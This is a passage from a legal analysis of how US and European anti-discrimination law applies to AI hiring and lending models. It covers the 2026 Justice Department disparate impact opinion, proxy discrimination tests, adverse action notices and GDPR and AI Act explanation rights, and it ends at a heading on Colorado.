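The Office of Legal Counsel applies this scheme to employment, replacing the state's districting goals with the employer's business goals and the alternative map with a different hiring practice. The reasoning in *Callais* about Congress's power doesn't transfer as easily. Section 2 enforces the Fifteenth Amendment, and the Court reasoned that Congress cannot enforce a ban on purposeful discrimination by outlawing mere effects. For Title VII, Congress can also rely on its power over interstate commerce, as Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue in a reply to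 the office, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

The Court's other objection could apply to Title VII. The Court complained that lower courts had applied section 2 in a way that forced states to sort voters by race, which would be a constitutional problem whatever power Congress used. Whether Title VII forces employers to do something similar is partly a question of fact. Kim and Johnson say the office offers no evidence that it does, and EEO Leaders makes the same criticism.

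### What the opinion binds

The opinion doesn't amend Title VII or bind judges, so rejected applicants can sue as before, and states can enforce their own laws. Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies it binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all of them, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only on the EEOC. The federal guidelines it condemns stay in force until the agencies repeal them. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

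The office expressly excluded age discrimination because age classifications receive less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones. Even in the office's own view, then, its reasoning doesn't affect an older applicant's claim that hiring software screens out people over 40. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate impact case is on its way to the Supreme Court, so judges may end up adopting the office's reasoning.

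### The three limits, applied to a hiring model

The office sets three limits on disparate impact claims and regards all of them as essential. Suppose a call-centre company trains a model on data about its past staff to predict which applicants will stay for a year. The inputs include commuting distance, education, earlier jobs and the applicant's web browser. The model passes 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants.

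To establish business necessity, the company need only show that the model is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel lists background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school diplomas as presumptively job-related, and presumes the same of employment practices in general. A practice can fail only if it has no plausible connection to the job.

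The call centre's model would easily pass the office's rule. The federal guidelines of 1978, as Heriot describes them, would require the company to prove that the scores correlate with job performance strongly enough to justify the gap, and to document as many as 34 "essential" items. Under the office's rule, a correlation of 0.1 would probably be enough, even though it accounts for only 1% of the variation among workers. The company wouldn't need to explain why people with one browser stay longer than people with another.

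A firm that asks a general-purpose language model to rate CVs gains even more, because a presumption in its favour would mean it didn't have to collect evidence that the ratings predict anything. According to the Justice Department, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance", but a firm could meet this limit with a tool that barely predicts performance. EEO Leaders objects that the office has given employers broad latitude to use untested AI tools, and that its presumption contradicts the statute. The second objection is strong, because Title VII makes the employer "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and a party with that burden doesn't normally start with a presumption in its favour.

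The low bar follows from the office's premise. A court looking for hidden intent needs to know whether the firm sincerely wanted the tool for its predictions, and the quality of those predictions matters much less. But even on that premise, the limit suits managers better than software. A manager who insists on a pointless requirement turns away good workers for no visible gain, so it is natural to suspect another motive, whereas a firm that uses pointless software is more likely to have believed its vendor.

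To establish causation, the plaintiff must prove that the model itself caused the gap, rather than "external factors" or another of the employer's practices. When she files her claim, before she can demand the company's records, she must also state facts that make this plausible. This is hard to do if she knows only that she applied and heard nothing back.

The reference to external factors leaves unclear what counts as causing a gap. Suppose most of the gap comes from commuting distance, and Black applicants live further away because of segregated housing. The model causes the gap in that it turns a difference in addresses into a difference in job offers, and the gap would shrink if the company dropped that input. Segregated housing also causes it, and the company had nothing to do with that. The office, borrowing from a Supreme Court housing case, wants to shield businesses from liability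 for disparities "they did not create", which suggests that it would treat housing as the cause. But Duke Power didn't create the unequal schools behind its applicants' test scores either, so on this reading *Griggs* was wrongly decided.

The plaintiff must prove that another available practice would produce a smaller gap and serve the company's purposes equally well, with cost taken into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", that alone doesn't create enough risk of intentional discrimination, and the company wins.

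Here software could help plaintiffs. In *Callais*, the Supreme Court observed that experts can generate thousands or even millions of maps, so a plaintiff can easily find a better one if it exists. An expert with the call centre's data could train thousands of models. Suppose she tests one on 1,000 past workers and it matches the company's accuracy of about 80%, but has a gap of 8 points instead of 20. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1000), or about 1.3 points, so the company can reply that the new model may be a point less accurate. If a judge thinks this makes the models' equal accuracy reasonably debatable, hardly any alternative will qualify, because no finite test can prove that two models are exactly equal.

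The company can also name other goals, such as low maintenance or support from its existing vendor, and the office gives employers wide latitude to define what they want. Justice Kagan foresaw states using the same tactic. *Callais* also bars plaintiffs from using race to draw their alternative map, a condition the office doesn't include in its limits. If judges extended that condition to hiring, an expert would have trouble looking for a smaller racial gap, since she can't measure the gap without looking at race.

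### What a "strong inference" would be about

An inference of intent has to be about particular people. At the call centre, they could be the people who chose the inputs, outcome and cutoff, or those who decided to keep using the model. (If an outside developer made those choices, the court would also have to decide whose intent counts.) If none of them wanted fewer Black staff, an inference that they did would be false. A supporter of the office's position should accept that most of the harms Barocas and Selbst described, such as those from sparse data and coarse features, would be lawful.

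The British medical school whose admissions program copied the prejudices of earlier staff is hard to judge by intent. If there was any intent, it belonged to those staff, and perhaps not to whoever built or used the program. Under *Callais*, judges must give past discrimination much less weight than present discrimination. A rejected woman might still win a disparate treatment claim if the program relied on her sex and the law required only causation. Otherwise, a school could automate its old prejudices and escape liability because nobody there still held them.

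Heriot's argument also weakens the office's use of gaps as evidence of intent. If nearly every criterion has unequal effects, a gap is very weak evidence that an employer meant to exclude anyone. Suppose that 5% of employers choose their criteria in order to exclude a group, that all of those criteria produce a gap, and that 95% of criteria chosen for other reasons do too. Finding a gap then raises the probability of intent from 5% to about 5.2%. Almost all the evidence of intent has to come from something else, such as a missing business reason or a refusal to adopt an alternative.

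The majority in *Callais* denied that plaintiffs must prove intent, and said that its approach spares judges from having to decide whether a whole legislature had a racial motive. "Strong inference" could therefore be read more generously, as a legal label for conduct without a good explanation. On this reading, a firm that passed over a fairer model and can't say why would be liable, even if nobody there wanted the gap. This would make the rule much more useful against AI, but it would also turn it from a rule about intent into ordinary disparate impact law with a heavier burden on the plaintiff.

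### Keeping a model with a known gap

A firm that tests its model may find a gap between groups and keep the model anyway. The leading case on whether this counts as intent is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans priority for civil service jobs, and nearly all its veterans were men. Legislators must have known that this would disadvantage women, but the Supreme Court upheld the law. It held that discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. The decision-maker must have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to the group, not merely "in spite of" it.

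If an audit reveals the call centre's 20-point gap and the company keeps the model because it predicts well, the company acts in spite of the gap. A manager who keeps it because she likes the workforce it produces acts because of the gap, and the neutral formula doesn't excuse her. It is harder to say which description fits if the vendor then offers a version that predicts equally well, costs the same and has half the gap, and the company does nothing. The Office of Legal Counsel is more favourable to plaintiffs here than its critics suggest, because it accepts that refusing an alternative with no downside makes it more likely that the employer wanted the effect.

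But companies often leave working software alone, and a company that doesn't care about the gap hasn't kept the software because of it. One test is whether the company would have switched if the gap had run against white applicants. If so, race affected the decision. A plaintiff can seldom prove this unless the company has previously fixed a gap that ran against white applicants. *The Invisible Ban* (2021), a law review article on "negligent disparate impact", proposes tort law as a template. A negligence rule could cover the indifferent company, because negligence is a failure to take reasonable care and doesn't require a wish to do harm.

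An intent rule also gives companies a reason not to test their models for gaps between groups, since a company that never tests can't knowingly keep a gap. Labor economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits in recent years (*DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026). One of them, Dubravka Tosic, still advised employers to keep collecting data, because they will need it if someone sues.

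Switching models carries a different risk, because the office maintains that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If the call centre adopts the new version to narrow the gap, it may have discriminated against white applicants, but if it refuses, a court may infer that it discriminated against Black applicants. The company would be safe if it had another reason to switch, but it may not have one, because the office requires the alternative to be equally good in every other respect.

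## Treating a proxy as the forbidden ground

Under the third position, a rejected applicant could win by showing that a model lowered her score for attending a women's college, even if she had no evidence that anyone meant to exclude her. This position keeps the reason-based standard but doesn't require intent. It treats reliance on a close enough proxy as reliance on the trait itself.

American law offers limited support for treating a proxy as the forbidden ground. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) reports that most scholars assume a US firm avoids disparate treatment if it leaves the protected trait out of its model and doesn't pick other inputs in order to harm a group. A court might find disparate treatment in more cases if it read "because of" in Title VII as requiring only causation. Support is stronger in Europe, where direct discrimination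 doesn't require intent.

### Direct discrimination by software

The leading statement of the position is *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), by the Oxford researchers Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth. Most European scholars had assumed that indirect discrimination was the right tool for algorithms. The paper argues that software can also discriminate directly, in two ways that European courts already recognise when people discriminate. Kelly-Lyth summarised the argument in *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023).

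Inherent discrimination occurs when a criterion is so close to a protected trait that using the criterion amounts to using the trait. For example, a model might give a lower score to a CV that names a girls' school than to one that names a boys' school. An employer that deducted five points for girls' schools on a paper form would be liable whatever the person adding up the points was thinking. Kelly-Lyth sees no reason for a different result when software deducts the points.

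Subjective discrimination occurs when a trait influences the decision-maker, consciously or not. The three authors regard a model that has learned from biased human decisions as automated implicit bias. On this view, the British medical school whose program copied its staff's prejudices discriminated directly, and a court wouldn't have to decide whose intent counted. EU law also makes it easy to identify a defendant. The rule in the directives that there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination" doesn't require a human wrongdoer, so Kelly-Lyth would hold the employer liable whether it built or bought the software.

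The subjective kind is hard to apply. Kelly-Lyth imagines a model that favours people who speak slowly and use active verbs, because such people have made more sales. If the clients prefer men, and men more often talk this way, the model is predicting whom the clients will like. She thinks using it for promotions could then be direct discrimination, since EU law doesn't let employers defer to their customers' prejudices. But slow speech might help anyone to sell, and no one can tell from the sales records alone which explanation is right.

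Other accounts of direct discrimination fit software less well. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, say that it occurs when the decision-maker regards a person's trait as a factor in favour of treating them worse. A scoring formula doesn't regard traits in any way, so a court that followed this account would presumably have to ask what the people who adopted the formula were thinking, and the claimant would have to prove something close to intent.

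### When a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a trait

Inherent discrimination has a clearer basis in case law. The Court of Justice of the European Union finds direct discrimination when a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, even if it never mentions that characteristic. The court's rule on pregnancy comes from *Dekker* (1990), where it reasoned that only women can be refused a job for being pregnant.

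Later cases extended the idea to criteria that also disadvantage people outside the protected group. The pension scheme in *Maruko* (2008) paid survivors' benefits only to spouses, at a time when same-sex couples couldn't marry. In *Hay* (2013), a French collective agreement gave extra leave and a bonus to employees who married but not to those who entered a civil partnership. Heterosexual couples in civil partnerships also lost out, but the Court still found direct discrimination by sexual orientation because same-sex couples had no way to qualify.

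British judges require "exact correspondence", which means that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the trait. In the classic case, *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool was free for people over the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay and women of the same age didn't. The rule left most men unaffected, but it met the test because everyone it disadvantaged through the different pension ages was a man.

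The European cases are not easy to reconcile. In *WABE* and *Müller* (2021), the Court held that a workplace ban on all visible signs of belief was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a belief, but that a ban on large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. Yet the second ban also applies to an employee wearing a large political badge. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court refused to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin, since a country may contain several ethnic groups.

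Weerts and colleagues think that most of these results fit a but-for test. A man of 62 would have reached pension age but for his sex, and a Muslim woman would not wear a headscarf but for her religion. They infer that the link between the criterion and the protected trait must be deterministic, so a statistical tendency wouldn't be enough, though they acknowledge that no court has expressly said so. Parviainen's *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* (2024) proposes a looser approach. Courts could ask what proportion of the people disadvantaged by a criterion have the trait, and what proportion of the protected group the criterion excludes. She suggests that a figure close to 100% on either might be enough.

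The two approaches can give different answers. An audit of one real CV-screening tool found that it treated being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as the best signs of a good employee. If a tool accepted only people called Jared, it would exclude practically every woman, so Parviainen would find direct discrimination. But it would also exclude nearly every man, so women would make up only slightly over half of the people rejected, which is far from exact correspondence. Parviainen doubts that lacrosse is linked closely enough to sex, because some women play it and many men don't.

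A real tool would probably add a few points for "Jared" instead of rejecting everyone else. Many of the European cases concern rules that deny people a benefit entirely, and it isn't clear how a court would apply those cases to a small bonus in a score.

Exact tests also allow odd defences. Parviainen considers a tool that rejects any CV containing the word "maternity". It would also reject a man who had worked on a maternity ward, so the criterion doesn't affect only women and the reasoning in *Dekker* doesn't apply. A sensible judge would probably disregard him, but the cases don't establish how many such men a judge may disregard.

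### Why the proxy predicts

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination as the use of a neutral input that disproportionately harms a protected group and predicts the outcome because it correlates with the forbidden trait. In the slides *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, Prince (2020) gives the example of a life insurer that uses people's Facebook likes. The likes help to predict mortality because they correlate with race, and race correlates with mortality.

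Suppose the call centre from the previous section has 100 Black and 100 white workers. Because of a hostile supervisor, 40% of the Black workers quit within a year, compared with 20% of the white workers, and commute length has no effect. But 80 of the Black workers live far away, compared with only 20 of the white workers. Among the 100 distant workers, 32 Black and 4 white workers quit, or 36%. Among the 100 who live nearby, 8 Black and 16 white workers quit, or 24%. A model trained without data on race will learn that distance predicts quitting, and will give distant applicants lower scores. Within each racial group, however, distance predicts nothing, so it is useful to the model only because it stands in for race.

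If long commutes wear people out, workers of both races who live far away will quit more often. Rejecting applicants who live far away would still exclude more Black people, but Prince and Schwarcz would call that ordinary disparate impact. Their definition therefore distinguishes two cases that look identical in the model's overall results.

They classify proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact rather than disparate treatment, but their definition gives supporters of the third position a principled reason to say that a firm that uses distance is, in effect, using race. They propose, as one remedy, requiring models that isolate the predictive power of variables other than the protected trait. A developer could do this by including race when fitting the model, so that the weight on distance reflects only how well it predicts among people of the same race, and then scoring every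 applicant as if they were all of one race. In the example above, distance would get no weight.

The definition is hard to apply. Someone has to know both the race of past workers and what happened to them, and most inputs will be mixed cases. For example, commuting distance may affect how tired people are and also carry information about race. Courts or lawmakers would then have to decide how much of its usefulness may come from race.

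### Proxy capacity and proxy use

Weerts and colleagues, building on a framework by the computer scientist Michael Tschantz, distinguish proxy capacity from proxy use. Proxy capacity is the extent to which the protected trait can be recreated from an input, and proxy use is whether that input influences the model's output. They argue that to establish direct discrimination, a claimant must show that the input is inextricably linked to the trait and that its use leaves members of the group worse off.

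They illustrate capacity with a well-known dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. One field records each person's relationship to the head of the household. It lists 19,716 people as husbands, all but one of them men. The field has very high proxy capacity for sex. The link is more than statistical, since a husband would be called a wife but for his sex.

Suppose a lender uses data that include this field to train a model that predicts default. If income and debts provide all the useful information, and the training method penalises complexity, the model may give the field a weight of zero. Changing "husband" to "wife" would then not change any score. The field meets the test for capacity but not the test for use, so the lender hasn't treated anyone worse because of it. Similarly, software can often infer skin colour from a photograph of a face, but not every face recognition system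 uses that information to anyone's disadvantage.

European courts require the proxy to have had a significant influence on the decision, though it need not be the only cause or even the main one. Being part of the background is not enough. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that none of it would have happened if she had been a man, but the tribunal held that he dismissed her because the relationship had broken down, not because of her sex.

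To check whether a model uses a particular input, an expert can do a counterfactual test, changing the input's value and running the model again. Photographs are harder to test because the expert would need two images that differ only in skin colour. The test also requires access to the model, whereas anyone with suitable data can measure capacity. Firms and outside auditors may therefore be tempted to measure only capacity.

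### Combinations of harmless inputs

A model can also build a proxy from inputs that reveal little separately. Weerts and colleagues describe a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. The school now has many female graduates, so its name alone doesn't reveal an applicant's sex, and neither does the applicant's age. Together, the two identify the older graduates as men. Location data can also act as a proxy. A phone that reports its position to the nearest metre can show whether its owner uses the men's or the women's toilets, or regularly visits a mosque.

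Many combinations of data will be harder to understand than the school example, even once someone has noticed them. Parviainen imagines a video interview tool that combines the speed of an applicant's eye movements, background noise, browser version and the time taken to finish. Even if this combination tracked a protected trait, an applicant would have trouble persuading a judge that the decision was based on that trait.

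An auditor can look for such proxies by training a second model to guess the trait from all the inputs. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the firm, so that the auditor's model can find the same kinds of patterns. If its guesses are accurate, that proves the inputs together have proxy capacity, but it doesn't identify the combination responsible or show that the firm's model uses it. Testing each combination separately produces false alarms. A hundred inputs form 161,700 sets of three, and a test that is wrong 5% of the time would flag about 8,000 of them even if none were related to the trait.

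When groups differ in the outcome being predicted, such as how often they default on loans, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce that difference, whichever inputs it uses. Banning every combination of inputs that carries group information would then come close to banning accurate prediction.

Language models make it even harder to regulate inputs one at a time, because they process a whole CV, and even the applicant's writing style may reveal the protected trait.

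### Putting a number on proxy capacity

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a numerical test that lenders could apply to each input. Nirek Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods, so it stands to gain if lenders adopt them.

The test starts by dividing the values of one input into ranges, such as ten ranges with equal numbers of people. For each range, the lender calculates what share of the people belong to the group in question. It then takes the highest of these shares and flags the input if that share is at least

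T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of everyone in the data and B is the strength of evidence that the lender requires. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Before anyone looks at the input, the odds that a person belongs to the group are π to 1 − π. If group members are B times as likely as other people to have a value in some range, then learning that a person falls in that range multiplies the odds by B. T is the same result, written as a share.

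Sharma mostly uses B = 19, as an illustration. If the group makes up half the population, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 19 to 1, so T is 0.95. It might seem simpler to use 0.95 as the cut-off for every group, but this would demand very different amounts of evidence:

| Group's share of the population (π) | T when B = 19 | Value of B that a fixed cut-off of 0.95 would demand |
|---|---|---|
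| 3% | 0.37 | 614 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 76 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 19 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 4.75 |

A small group may make up less than 95% of the people with a given input value even when that value is very revealing. In the 1994 census data, people recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander make up 3.1% of the total but 82% of those born in India. A fixed cut-off of 0.95 would not flag birth in India as a proxy, but Sharma's threshold for this group, 0.38, does.

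Sharma looks for the most revealing range because averages can hide it. In one simulation, the group was concentrated in a tenth of the input's range, near the middle. The highest share was 0.91, but the input's correlation with group membership was only 0.02. A flexible model could find that range and treat the people in it differently. Weerts and colleagues had measured the link between relationship and sex in the census data with mutual information, an average on which 1 means a perfect match. The score was only 0.271, even though "husband" and "wife" reveal sex almost perfectly.

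The test has a serious weakness for ZIP codes, the input that matters most in lending. American lenders usually don't know their applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Sharma shows how to lower T to allow for errors in these estimates, but the correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to the input being tested. Sharma acknowledges that the correction fails for ZIP codes, because they are used to produce the estimates.

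The test also measures only proxy capacity, not whether the model uses the input. Unlike Prince and Schwarcz's definition, it does not take into account what the model predicts. Sharma sees this as an advantage because the result for an input does not depend on the prediction task. But it means that flagging an input does not establish discrimination. The test flags birth in India, China and several other countries as a proxy for race, although the European Court held in *Jyske Finans* that country of birth is not inextricably linked to ethnic origin.

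### Adjusting an input instead of deleting it

Lenders usually delete inputs they identify as proxies. Sharma proposes altering these inputs so that they reveal less about the group but still help predict the outcome. A simple way to do this would be to cap the recorded length of an applicant's credit history. A very long history reveals that someone is old, but the difference between two years and ten may help predict risk.

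The general method trains a second model, the adjuster, to calculate a correction from each person's other inputs and add it to the flagged input. Training rewards the adjuster for lowering the highest group share and penalises it for large corrections. Training uses data on group membership, but the finished system doesn't need an applicant's group. Sharma notes that it is legally unsettled whether a firm may use group data in this way.

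In simulations, every flagged input passed the test after adjustment. Adjusting a strong predictor preserved 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost. Adding random noise also lowered the group share but reduced accuracy much more.

Sharma also tried the method on 2018 census data from California, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The adjusted input was education, and the group was people who gave their race as "some other race", about 12% of the total. Their share was highest among people without a high school diploma, at 29%. Deleting education reduced the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjuster cut the group's highest share to 16% and avoided about three quarters of the AUC loss from deleting education.

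These results are promising for a lender that wants to keep its predictions accurate, but they don't show that applicants are better off. A model can pass on both reported measures, accuracy and group share, while the gap in approval rates stays the same. The adjusted input may also still reveal the group when combined with other inputs, which the test doesn't check. Sharma accepts this limit and suggests that lenders also test for disparate impact.

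### How close is too close

Almost everything correlates with some protected trait, so Heriot's complaint about disparate impact applies to the third position too. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, treats being a proxy as a matter of degree and warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag many inputs. Requiring proof that an input was used removes some of them. Setting a high threshold for what counts as a proxy removes more, but it also lets through the inputs that cause the most concern.

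Suppose 20% of the call centre's applicants are Black, but 50% of those with the longest commutes are. A long commute then raises the odds that an applicant is Black from 1:4 to 1:1, so the strength of evidence is only 4. With B = 19, the threshold is 83%, so commuting distance is not flagged as a proxy. With B = 3, the threshold falls to 43% and it is flagged. Sharma used B = 3 to flag education in the California data. With B = 19, the threshold there would have been about 72%, far above the actual 29%. A strict definition of a proxy therefore catches "husband" but leaves segregated housing to disparate impact law. A loose one puts ordinary qualifications under suspicion.

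Deleting inputs can also hurt the group it is supposed to protect. Suppose an employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and people without career breaks succeed in the job 60% of the time. Of the women, 300 have taken a break, always for maternity leave, and they also succeed 60% of the time. Of the men, 100 have taken a break for other reasons, and only 30% of them succeed. The employer interviews anyone whose predicted chance of success is at least 55%. If the model's inputs include the reason for each break, all the women and 90% of the men get interviews. If the reason is deleted but the break itself is still recorded, everyone who took a break has a predicted chance of 52.5%, so only 70% of the women get interviews, while the men's rate stays at 90%.

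"Maternity leave" as the recorded reason for a career break is an almost perfect proxy for sex, so a cautious employer deletes it. The remaining data show only that 400 people took breaks and that 210 of them (52.5%) succeeded, so the model rejects all 400. The share of women who get an interview falls from 100% to 70%, while the share of men stays at 90%. The deletion makes the model less accurate and turns a 10-point gap in women's favour into a 20-point gap against them. A test for proxy use would have found that the deleted input was helping women, but a test for capacity can't detect this.

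The same problem arises with the protected trait itself. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, calls it a paradox because a firm must ignore the trait to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. He concludes, as Sharma later did, that firms should modify the data their algorithms use, because blocking protected traits rarely works when other information can act as a proxy.

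If the law uses a threshold, someone has to choose it. Sharma leaves the threshold, B, to the lender, to reflect "the organization's position and its domain expertise". That lets the lender decide which of its inputs are suspect, and it has a commercial reason to set B high. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes instead that lawmakers develop caps on "permissible proxy power" as courts and developers learn more about which variables are revealing. This would at least give the choice to someone other than the defendant. European judges are unlikely to supply a figure, since they generally prefer to judge each case in context.

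Sharma suggests that lenders could calibrate B against inputs that people already accept. Credit scores, for example, differ clearly between demographic groups, but the industry has agreed that they don't create a risk of disparate treatment. It probably tolerates them because they predict default well. If so, the industry is excusing a proxy because it is useful. The disparate treatment standard is supposed to rule out that kind of justification, while the disparate impact standard considers it openly through the business necessity defence.

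## Requiring reasons and human review

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that when a bank's website automatically refuses a loan, the customer can't see why, or whether the system refuses, say, women more often than men. She may have a good claim about outcomes, intent or proxies and never learn of it. The fourth position is that the firm should have to state its reasons and let her contest them, whatever the law counts as discrimination. American lenders have had a duty of this kind for about fifty years, but American employers can usually reject an applicant without explaining why.

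### Reasons for refusing credit

Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, partly to discourage discrimination and partly so that rejected applicants could learn what to improve. A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice, which either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender's explanation to include the "principal reason(s)". A lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

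*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) official commentary on this rule, requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe factors they actually scored. A lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may read "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The Bureau sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender must give the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

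The Bureau later issued two circulars on complex models. In the first, it warned that a lender cannot excuse a bad notice by saying its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In the second, it told lenders that they often couldn't rely on the checklist of reasons in its own sample forms (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023). The Bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

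Withdrawing the circulars mainly removed a clear signal that the Bureau cares how lenders explain AI decisions. The circulars interpreted Regulation B, which remains in force along with its commentary, and both require accurate reasons from every lender, whatever software it uses. A lender that can't work out the reasons for its model's decision still can't lawfully send the notice. In April 2026 the Bureau amended the regulation to remove disparate impact liability, but notices are not among the three areas of change listed in Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026).

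### How a lender ranks its reasons

In a simple scorecard, each factor earns points and the lender adds them up. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with a baseline and lists the largest shortfalls. If the score is a weighted sum of inputs, the shortfall on input *i* is

wᵢ(bᵢ − xᵢ)

where *w* is the weight, *x* the applicant's value and *b* the baseline value. The CFPB accepts two baselines. One is the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, and the other is the average for all applicants.

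Suppose a bank requires 180 points and an applicant gets 154:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 58 | 66 | 8 | 92 | 34 |
| Debt relative to income | 44 | 48 | 4 | 64 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 32 | 34 | 2 | 50 | 18 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 34 | 14 | 34 | 14 |
| Total | 154 | 182 | 28 | 240 | 86 |

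Length of residence is the rejected applicant's main problem when she is compared with people who barely passed, accounting for half the shortfall. But it is the least important of the four factors when she is compared with all applicants, so a bank that lists three reasons would leave it out. The bank has done nothing wrong in either case. The rankings differ because people who barely passed have much worse payment histories than the average applicant but have lived at their addresses just as long.

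She may care more about what would have got her the loan. She needed 26 more points, which a better payment history could have earned her. If length of residence can earn at most 40 points, a longer stay at her address would have added at most 20, so the main reason under the first method couldn't have changed the result by itself.

The Bureau also allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method. This is a weak constraint because the two approved methods can rank the same factors in nearly opposite orders.

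Machine learning models add another difficulty because one input's effect can depend on another. Suppose a model deducts 30 points for a short residence, a short credit history or both, and an applicant has both. Changing either input alone won't affect the score, because the other still triggers the deduction. A notice based on changing one input at a time would therefore omit both real reasons. A court that applied but-for causation mechanically would have the same problem. A popular alternative uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The analyst starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one by one, records how the score changes at each step, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. Whichever of the two inputs is switched first accounts for the whole 30-point deduction, so each is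 assigned 15 points on average.

Shapley values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score, but the analyst has to choose the baseline and decide whether to allow combinations of inputs that no real person has. Krishna, Han and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), found that widely used explanation methods often differ on which inputs mattered most, and that the data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between them.

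### Explanation rights in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions in all fields, including hiring and renting. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Kelly-Lyth (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination*, presents both articles to lawyers as ways to get transparency in discrimination cases.

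In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for firms to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign off on each result. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same Court decided what information the firm must give. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer couldn't understand it, and neither would a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested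 that Dun & Bradstreet might instead explain to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

The ruling requires more than the American rule. A lender in Ohio can write "length of residence" without further explanation, while a European agency has to explain how it used that information. Explaining what would have changed the result is also more useful to the applicant than a ranking against an average. But the explanation still concerns only her own file, and because several different changes may each have been enough, the firm can often choose which to mention.

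Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output, so it avoids the problem with "solely". The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must also significantly affect the person seeking the explanation, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

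It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, according to a National Law Review report that month. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may formally apply already. But a firm could argue that nobody can invoke it until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

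### Notice, correction and review in Colorado

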